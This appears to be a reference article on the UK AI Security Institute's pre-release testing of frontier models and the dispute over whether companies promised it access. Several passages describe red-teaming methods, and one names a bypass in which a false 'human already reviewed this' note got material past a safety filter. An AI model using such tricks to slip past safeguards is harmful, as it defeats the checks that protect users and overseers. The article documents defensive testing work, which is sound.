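# Unkept promises of pre-deployment model access for the UK AI Safety Institute

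## The institute and how it tests a model before release

The UK AI Safety Institute is a British government research body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their protections. It opened in November 2023 and changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It mainly tests frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. Much of its work depends on pre-deployment access, in which a developer lets the institute's staff use a model before customers or the public can. In 2023 the British government said that the leading companies would grant this access, and people have disagreed since about what the companies promised and whether they delivered it.

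### Origin, place in government and legal position

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Seven months later the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. It was first housed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The paper also says the institute "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

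The institute put more emphasis on crime and national security when it changed its name in 2025. UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* lists the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's partners. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government said the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers underlying the model, so that anyone can run a copy.

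In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that a ministers' letter in September placed the institute more precisely in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AI investment and infrastructure went to the business department. The institute's directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

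The AI Security Institute is large for a government AI research body. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, up from a little over 30 in May 2024. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers".

Those agreements are voluntary. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on goodwill, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also warned in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It listed the missing power among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The government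 announced plans in 2024 for a statutory footing (a basis in an Act of Parliament), but no such Act exists.

### Terms, preparation and the choice of model

The fullest account of how a test runs is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. OpenAI added detail in September 2025 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, as did Anthropic the same month in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing body. All three accounts come from parties that have reason to make the arrangement look good. They are good evidence of what deep access involves, but not of how often it happens.

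Before a test, the institute and the developer agree on terms, because each is sharing something sensitive. The developer is giving access to an unreleased product, so the institute limits knowledge of each exercise to a named list of staff and uses one code name for the company and another for the test. The institute wants guarantees that the developer will not log what the testers type. A company that kept the test questions could, even by accident, train a later model on them, and that model would score well without having the ability being tested. In 2024 the two sides were still working out how much of its method the institute should reveal and how it should tell a developer about findings that involve national security.

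Before the model arrives, staff write the experiments, decide how to score them and outline the report, including the kind of headline claim they expect to make. They then have all this reviewed and approved. The institute compares the practice to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a method before they see the data. Staff prepare early partly because they have no time to design anything when a launch date is approaching.

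In its first year, the institute concentrated on testing systems likely to match or beat the best then available. It used the amount of computing power spent on training as a rough guide to which systems those would be, but conceded that this rule could miss other risky ones.

Choosing which version to test is harder. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keeps adjusting the model and its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse) until launch. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time for a proper test, but that checkpoint may behave differently from the finished product. The final version is the right one to test, but it exists only shortly before release. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and resemble the one that will be released. It described how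 similar they need to be as an open scientific question.

### What each form of access reveals

With ordinary access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. This is enough to check whether a customer could extract something dangerous, and to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It is a poor way to measure what the model can do, because if the model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, for example, the tester cannot tell whether the model is able to.

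For that reason the institute also asks for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers use it to measure the model's abilities, then test how well the safeguards contain those abilities in the version meant for release. The institute also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not, and a well-resourced attacker might try it too.

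Anthropic supplied model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could build an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against one layer of defence after another. They could also see live scores from the company's classifiers, the separate filters that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. With these scores, a tester can see which wording came closer to getting through and continue from there, whereas an attacker without them learns only that an attempt failed. One of the weaknesses that British and American government testers reported to Anthropic was that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the filter.

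OpenAI uses internal models to monitor conversations for biological misuse. It let the institute's testers read these models' chain of thought, the intermediate steps that some models write out before they answer, so the testers could see why a monitor had let something through. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, at least for the testers.

A successful attack under deep access shows where a defence is weak, but it does not show that an ordinary criminal could get through. OpenAI acknowledged that a malicious user would find some of the failures much harder to come across. The institute thought that, by the end of the work, anyone developing a universal attack (a jailbreak that works across many different requests) would have set off many warnings first and probably lost the account. A failed attack under ordinary access is even weaker evidence, because the testers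 may have run out of time.

Technical support is the least conspicuous kind of access. The institute asks for regular discussions with the company's own evaluators and for their internal results, which it uses to check its own findings. Anthropic gave the institute descriptions of its safeguards and lists of known vulnerabilities so that testers were not, in its words, "searching blindly for weaknesses". The institute confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations of both companies had benefited from non-public tools and details of safeguards.

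### The tests and the time they take

Once it has the model, the institute tests it in several ways. The quickest is a set of automated questions, with another AI model grading the answers against criteria that experts wrote. In agent tests, staff connect the model to software tools and have it carry out a long task by itself. In red teaming, specialists act as attackers, either following a set scenario or pursuing a broad goal such as "make a lot of money". In human uplift studies, which are the slowest method, the institute compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. It interprets the scores by comparing them with those of human experts, novices or earlier models.

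In 2024 the institute arranged these methods in three tiers, where a worrying result in one triggers the next. It called the scheme a pilot and an "ideal end state", so the timings are planned rather than taken from actual tests.

| Tier | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Work by hand to bring out abilities, new attacks, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
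| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

On these figures, a developer that hands over a model less than a week before launch will get, at best, unchecked results from the lightest tier. The institute says this tier has low accuracy and gives low confidence that the tests have reached the model's most advanced abilities. Testing a model that triggered all three tiers in turn would take a month or more.

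Short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is, because a tester who has not found the right prompt or tools records an ability as absent. Budget matters too, because an agent given more computing power can keep trying for longer. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

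Even an accurate test may leave the developer no time to act on the results if it finishes the day before launch.

### Report, repair and publication

After a test, the institute reports its findings to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads one of the institute's red teams, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

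With good access, the institute can keep looking for flaws while developers fix the ones it has found. It began probing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. It submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed its products in response to some, corrected its policy enforcement in response to others, and retrained some of its filters. Anthropic went further after one universal jailbreak, restructuring its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. Both companies concluded that ongoing work reveals more vulnerabilities than a single test before launch.

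The public may hear nothing of any of this. In Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*|

In an anniversary post from November 2024, the institute's director and chief technology officer explained that they could not release every result, since many contain sensitive material. The first full reports on named models came from joint tests with the institute's American counterpart, which later became CAISI. The institute published the report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and the one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that these were still the only two models with published performance tests in early 2026. That count leaves out work such as a November 2025 study of whether several Claude models behave as their developer intends. Some results also appear in a system card or model card, the document in which a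 developer reports how it tested a model and what it found.

### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. A minister later told Parliament that the institute had engaged with Anthropic on Mythos before deployment, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The published part of the work, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, covers only hacking ability.

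The first tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Such exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Staff gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

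Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part before it could properly attempt the industrial part. Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once inside the network, but could not conclude that it could do the same to well-defended systems.

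A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported. Both checkpoints had the same product name, so it matters which version a developer gives the institute.

### Why the timing matters, and what a test does not certify

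The institute needs no special permission to test a model that is already on sale, and it regularly does so. These later tests cover the product people use, and they can catch changes after launch, such as a new web-search tool or a better way to direct the model that an outside programmer has found. They also provide the baseline for judging the next model.

Testing a model before release leaves time to act on the results. The developer can still strengthen a filter, delay the launch or restrict who gets the model, and the government can warn the people who defend hospitals or power stations. After release, anyone who finds a weakness can exploit it. If the model is closed, meaning it runs on the developer's own computers, the company can still repair the safeguards or withdraw the service. It cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so only a test before release can affect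 whether the public gets the model.

The institute does not declare a model safe, even after an early and thorough test. DSIT said in 2023 that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and Ilott and Leung wrote that the results "are not 'government safety certificates'". The institute withholds such a verdict for legal reasons and because testing methods are too immature to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

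A bad result does not stop a launch either. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their public launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. In Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. The peer did not say whether Anthropic had fixed any of the weaknesses first. Under the voluntary arrangement, the company could decide whether to fix them before release.

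## What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The case that companies owed the institute access to their models rests on speeches, statements and company documents from June 2023 to May 2024. British ministers made nearly all the strong claims about access, while the companies wrote much less about it.

### The June 2023 pledge

Rishi Sunak made the first announcement on 12 June 2023, five months before the institute opened. He said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access was meant to help build better evaluations and help the government understand the systems' opportunities and risks.

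Sunak said the companies had pledged early or priority access, so either kind would have satisfied the pledge. Early access suggests that the government would see a model before the public did, while priority access could apply to a product already on sale, for example if the company put government researchers at the front of the queue. Sunak gave no deadline for supplying a model and did not say whether the pledge covered every new model or only some. He did not name a recipient either, though he had just been talking about the taskforce that later became the institute. A week later, it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

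Sunak named three companies and said that they had made a commitment, though he was vague about what it was. He quoted none of them, so his audience had to rely on his account.

### What the companies wrote before the summit

In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, from security controls to audits of training data. The list did not include giving the British government access to models. The closest areas were testing by outside attackers and "model reporting and information sharing". The government valued the latter because it would show officials more of what companies were building.

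Seven companies had policies on the government's page: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government published its own list of good practices on the same day, 27 October. In a note to its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government said these practices "do not represent government policy that must be enacted".

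Of the three companies, Google DeepMind came closest to confirming what Sunak had announced in June. Among its joint projects with the British government's taskforce, Google DeepMind (2023) listed work on "structured model access for selected researchers", and it reported that it was already giving outsiders this kind of access to one of its leading models. But the passage describes work in progress and does not mention unreleased models or commit the company to anything at its next launch.

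OpenAI already let outsiders test models before release, but it chose the testers itself. OpenAI (2023) described how external specialists adversarially tested GPT-4 before launch, and how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, got early access to check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI did not offer the British government similar access.

Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes three testers: ARC, a Stanford University project and an unnamed contractor that looked for misuse relevant to national security. Anthropic wrote that democratic governments "could—and should—play a larger role" in such work, but the government body it had been lobbying to fund was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anthropic also had a research access programme, which it had opened to selected researchers in 2022, before its model Claude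 was on sale. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says the programme is for people studying the safety of AI and its effects on society, with no special place for governments.

Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI reviewed powerful new models through a joint board before their first release. Microsoft was also preparing to have independent experts attack any highly capable model it trained itself. It also supported a licensing regime for such models, which would have gone well beyond voluntary access.

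When Donelan asked the companies about their policies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI answered partly by citing the voluntary safety commitments they had made to the American government at the White House in July 2023.

None of this seems to have lowered the companies' scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored the replies against the government's list and gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Anthropic lost points mainly over training data.

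### The Bletchley testing statement

The dispute centres on the Bletchley testing statement, which the British government issued on the second day of the summit and published as *Safety Testing* (2023). It is an unsigned chair's statement, the host's summary of what the participants concluded. It begins by listing the participants: the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and "industry leaders" from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

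In the statement, none of the ten companies undertakes to give the institute a model. Governments and companies together "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, "announced a shared objective" of supporting public trust in AI safety, and "acknowledged" that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. A company could agree with all three points without sharing its next model.

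In the last paragraph, which comes closest to a promise, the participants express an "ambition" to "work collaboratively to put into practice the outcomes of the session". Those outcomes are the acknowledgements above, so the ambition adds little to them.

The statement is more specific about who is responsible for testing. Developers have a "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" of their own models. Governments have an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for "frontier AI models developed within their countries", subject to local law. Eight of the ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were American. Under this division of responsibility, the US government was the one to see that someone outside those companies tested their next models.

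As partners, Britain and other governments were to work together "as appropriate" and, where they safely could, share test results with countries where a model would be deployed. That gave Britain a better claim to American test results than to American models. A further clause preserved governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their territory, but it gave Britain no new powers, and Britain had no existing power to demand a model.

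Google DeepMind's case was different because its headquarters are in London. Sunak had boasted in June that Google had chosen to bring its entire AI division together in Britain. If the company developed a model there, the statement would make the British government responsible for ensuring that outsiders tested it, but it does not oblige the company to cooperate.

The institute appears near the end of the document, as Britain's contribution to the joint effort. Its first milestone was to have its testing process ready for the next generation of models. The participants "welcomed" its creation along with other initiatives, and stressed the benefits of international collaboration on external tests before deployment. This is the closest the document comes to a promise, but the participants were only praising a general idea.

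### What Sunak told the press

Sunak described the same meeting in much stronger terms. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he announced that governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed "the agreement of the companies here today to deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models.

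The testing statement does not support that second claim, because it does not mention access of any kind. Sunak's reference to deepening access also implies that Britain already had some, presumably through the June pledge. But that pledge covered only three companies, and Sunak was now crediting everyone present.

He also changed the institute's target. The statement's goal was for the institute to have its tests ready for the coming models, "including those which will be deployed next year". In the speech, he said it would be ready to assess them "before they are deployed next year". Only the statement's wording would allow the institute to test a model after launch.

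In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak describes "a historic agreement" to test models before and after release. But in its own summary, the government stays closer to the statement, writing that both sides "recognised" that they had a role in testing.

The release also carries endorsements from two of the companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he was excited to see the institute launch, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he looked forward to "partnering closely". Neither mentioned giving it a model. If the government had just secured access to unreleased models from ten companies, it is odd that none of them said so in the release.

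Reporters had trouble establishing what the companies had agreed to. UKTN's *Rishi Sunak announces AI model test plan* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and others as signing on to a "non-binding agreement". LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* quotes Sunak as saying "So far we've got the co-operation we need", and adding that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually.

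### How the claim grew in Parliament

On 9 November Paul Scully, a technology minister, told MPs in a written statement on the summit that the government welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance to work with the Institute" to allow testing of their frontier models before deployment (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). This is the clearest official version of the promise because it identifies the institute as the tester and specifies that testing would happen before deployment.

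Scully did not name the companies that had made the commitments, and a company can "work with" a tester for months without agreeing terms. According to another part of the same account, the companies had agreed only to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. A company could do that by hiring a private tester, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, went further on 28 November. He told a House of Lords committee that the largest AI labs had "all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models to us", and had done so "voluntarily and uniquely to us" (Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The government had published the safety plans a month earlier, so anyone could check that part of his claim. He cited no document for the part about models, and he did not say that the companies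 would hand them over before release.

The committee's chair later asked whether Chinese companies had signed up to the testing agreements too. Camrose said they had not, and that "the ones on the list" were mostly American, apart from Mistral AI in France. Mistral had not published a safety policy with the other companies in October, but it is on the list of participants at the top of the Bletchley testing statement. Camrose seems to have treated that list as a list of companies that had agreed to hand over their models. If so, he was describing the statement incorrectly, and his evidence does not point to a separate deal.

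The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what sanction a business would face if it declined the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the business might be breaking an existing rule, in which case the usual penalties would apply. Otherwise, he said, the refusal would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate". Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official sitting beside him, defended the voluntary approach, saying the institute could start work at once while legislation would take time.

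### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made written promises of their own at the next summit, in Seoul, where they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (or Seoul commitments) on 21 May 2024. The UK Government announced signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as the American firms, and more had joined by February 2025.

In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to follow voluntary commitments. That verb is much firmer than any used at Bletchley. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. The framework had to state what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set these thresholds themselves, taking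 advice from governments "as appropriate".

Two of the eight numbered paragraphs cover what companies should tell outsiders. In paragraph VII, companies promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above". They may withhold details that would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share those details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, they promise to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

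The words "if at all" make it very hard to read paragraph VIII as a promise of access. A company that never gave a government access to its models could comply by publishing a sentence saying so. It would have a harder time showing that it had complied if it gave the institute months of access but never explained the institute's role.

Other parts of the text address outside testing but do not require a government to do it. Under Paragraph I, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their home governments, but they do not have to arrange any. The introduction commits them to "internal and external red-teaming", but they can choose the external team.

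Britain is also poorly placed to receive information under the commitments, which define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American, and none was British unless Google DeepMind is counted separately from its parent. The press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind", but the commitments list only "Google", which has its headquarters in California. The institute could still qualify as a "trusted actor" if a company chose to treat it as one.

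The text also does not specify what trusted actors should receive. Eight months later, Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, was still working through what companies should make public and what they should share only with trusted actors. OpenAI had described the commitments in similar terms at the time, saying they called on companies to develop and deploy models safely "while sharing information about their risk mitigation measures".

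The Bletchley testing statement did not become a promise by the companies at Seoul either. World leaders acknowledged it in a separate agreement, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), but the companies' own commitments do not acknowledge it.

The government did not separate the Seoul commitments from the access agreed at Bletchley. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the science department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given reports that three of four developers had yet to provide that access. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Those agreements are about assessing risks and publishing information, so the reply did not answer the question about access. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach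 of trust’*, reported that the 60 parliamentarians who accused the company in 2025 relied on the Seoul agreements.

### The dispute over whether a promise existed

The reports of missing access in spring 2024 set off an argument on online AI safety forums. One commenter had seen many accusations that OpenAI and Anthropic had broken a promise, and went looking for it. At first the commenter found only an ambiguous statement by Sunak. They later came across the Bletchley testing statement, but no link to it appeared in the news stories they had found. The statement seemed to contain no commitment by any company to submit future models to the institute. The commenter worried that accusing companies of breaking promises they never made weakens the incentive to keep real ones.

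Others thought the companies had probably made a verbal promise. Sunak had publicly announced an agreement, and the government had repeated it in a press release that quoted company leaders. None of them had disputed it. When reporters later asked about missing access, no company seemed to have replied that it had never agreed to provide any, though that would have been the obvious defence. One of those who held this view concluded that the companies had likely broken the spirit of a handshake agreement, but accepted that they had not broken any specific written commitment. Another participant remembered hearing from many people in AI policy, including some at the institute, that the companies had made such commitments.

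Much of the disagreement is about how much the companies' silence proves. A company that had promised nothing still had reasons to keep quiet, because a denial would have meant saying publicly that the prime minister had exaggerated, possibly while the company was negotiating access terms with his institute. Some participants thought the companies still deserved criticism, because they must have known that people in government believed in the promise and did not correct them. That may be a fair complaint about candour, but it does not show that anyone made the promise.

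The silence is therefore weak evidence. The ministers' statements should count for more, since Scully and Camrose were informing Parliament and had no obvious reason to invent a deal. But they were also reporting on their own government's success, and Camrose may have misread the testing statement. The recollections from inside the institute would be the best evidence of a verbal deal if they included a name, a date or a company. None of the participants produced a letter or minutes.

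The Seoul commitments are the only promises from this period for which companies agreed to a published text, and that text does not require them to give the institute access. Politicians reported the promises of early or priority access in June 2023, deeper access in Sunak's closing speech and pre-deployment testing in Scully's account. The companies may well have made these promises, but the strongest version, that every company at Bletchley would give the institute each frontier model in time for a proper test, is an inference. Scully did not say how long before launch a model would arrive or what kind of access the institute would get, so a company could have handed over an ordinary customer version three days before release and argued that it had kept its word.

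The evidence also varies by company. It is strongest for Google DeepMind. Sunak named it in June, and the company wrote in October that it was working with the taskforce on model access. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence is that Sunak named them in his June announcement. For Meta, Amazon and the rest, it depends on ministers' statements about "the companies here today" and "companies in attendance".

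## The 2024 reports that most developers had not given access

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not let the institute test their new models before release. It credited only Google DeepMind with giving access. Campaigners and MPs soon repeated the story, and by the end of May a parliamentary committee wanted the government to name any company that had refused.

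### What Politico reported about each company

*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by MPs on the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, gives the article's title as "Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal" and its date as 19 April. *RobertM's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, quotes several of the article's main passages.

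The case against Anthropic was the most complete because it had already released its latest models, in March. Politico reported that the company had not yet let the institute test any model before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, identified the March models in its newsletter as Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model then publicly available. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico on the record that the company was working with the institute on how governments might test models before release. In the quoted passages, he does not dispute that the institute lacked pre-release access.

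According to "four people close to the matter", neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the institute access to the new models they were about to release. These were probably GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May, and Llama 3, whose first versions Meta released in April. This was a weaker charge than the one against Anthropic, because a company could still share a model it had not yet released. The Center for AI Safety omitted this distinction when it wrote that all three companies had "failed to share their models" before deployment.

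Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing of its Gemini model. The Financial Times had reported much the same in February. According to Digital Watch's summary of that report, *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, the institute was testing both existing and unreleased models, including the unreleased Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini. Neither account describes what the testers could do with it. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that had interviewed dozens of people working on AI evaluations and related fields, found that access usually meant sending prompts to a model through the same kind of software connection that business customers use. Testers could not examine the training data. Google DeepMind may have given the institute more than that, but being the only company to give access does not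 show that it did.

These accounts cover four developers, so "most developers" means three of the four that reporters asked about. The Bletchley testing statement also listed Amazon, Microsoft, Inflection, Mistral and xAI, but nobody seems to have reported in spring 2024 whether those five had given the institute any access.

### The companies' explanations

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to the arrangement itself. He told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Meta's position was that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. If that paraphrases Clegg, it makes him sound more hostile than he was,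 since he was talking about where a company should concentrate its efforts.

Clegg had a point about duplication. The United States, Japan and Singapore had set up safety institutes by May 2024, and by November an international network included ten such bodies. A developer that gave each of them several weeks with every new model would have had to wait months to launch or support ten sets of testers at once. The British institute accepted part of this argument. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that a network of institutes could share the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with governments. The Bletchley testing statement also left outside tests of Meta's models mainly to the US government.

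But referring the British government to its American counterpart did not solve its access problem in April 2024. The two governments had signed a partnership at the start of that month, and the only joint exercise they had firmly announced would use a publicly available model. Testing after release was also less useful for Meta than for any other developer, because Meta could not recall downloaded copies of its open-weight Llama models.

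Jack Clark objected that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." The AI Security Institute's experience partly supports him. In its October 2024 account of its first year, the institute described delivering rigorous tests on tight timelines, particularly before deployment, as a key challenge. Still, it had tested at least one model before release by then, and Anthropic had been working with outside testers since before the summit. The difficulty explains why a test of Claude 3 might have been rushed or incomplete, but it does not explain very well why there was no test at all, unless the two sides had failed to agree on terms in time.

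According to the Center for AI Safety, unnamed people at the companies gave Politico two further reasons: testing might leak intellectual property, and it might delay a launch. Developers were already pressing the institute about delay in February. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, relayed the Financial Times' report that companies wanted faster tests and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault.

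These were reasonable questions for a company to ask before handing over an unreleased product. The second had no clear answer, because the institute took no responsibility for release decisions while ministers said they expected developers to act on its findings. A company could not be sure whether a bad result would remain a private bug report or lead the government to press for a later launch. The questions also show that some developers were at least discussing tests, so a flat refusal seems unlikely. The summit more likely produced an agreement in principle and left the terms for later.

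Hogarth defended the programme in February by saying that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". In his May progress report he wrote only that the leading companies had agreed to "collaborate on safety evaluations". He may not have meant anything by the change, but the second commitment is much easier for a company to meet.

### The evidence against the report

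The government's public position was that pre-deployment testing was already happening. On 17 April, two days before the date the committee gives for Politico's article, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, in the House of Commons whether the institute had had access to the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had changed their models when it asked them to. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), from the official record of Parliament, records her reply that the institute was the first in the world to be testing models both before and after deployment, "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park". She would not say which models, because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". When asked about changes to the models, she said only that the government expected "relevant action"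 where the institute found risks.

In her answer, Donelan confirmed that some pre-deployment testing was going on but did not say how many developers were involved. A single test of one company's model would have made her answer true.

Hogarth was more specific in his progress report of May 2024, writing that the institute had run its tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the chancellor had announced in the Budget. If that model was Gemini, this agrees with Politico's report that one developer had given access. Some people nevertheless took it as evidence that Politico was wrong.

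In the same week, a minister told Parliament that the institute had conducted its first pre-deployment testing on "advanced AI systems", according to the transcript in *Parliamentary Debate*. The minister named no company. The plural could mean that the institute had tested a second model, but it could just as easily be imprecise wording.

Hogarth also reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and promised to share more in due course. "Engagement" could mean something short of access, such as Anthropic's discussions about how testing might work or the questions that companies were asking in February. Hogarth was writing as head of the institute on the eve of the Seoul summit, where the government wanted further commitments from the same companies. He had good reason to say that three or four developers had given access if he could, but confidentiality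 terms may have prevented him. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that month that the institute would not publicly name the companies whose models it had tested, even for the results it had just published on models already on sale.

Only a comment in *RobertM's Shortform* directly contradicts Politico. The commenter had heard privately, from people at the institute and at a company described only as "OpenAI or Anthropic", that the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before deployment. They reportedly could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

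This evidence is second-hand and anonymous, and the people behind it worked for the two kinds of organisation that the article had embarrassed. It still deserves some weight, because the institute keeps its work secret even from its own staff. A person who had worked on a test would know that it had happened, but someone else close to the institute's work could honestly be unaware of it. That makes claims that no access had been given, such as the one by Politico's four sources, unreliable.

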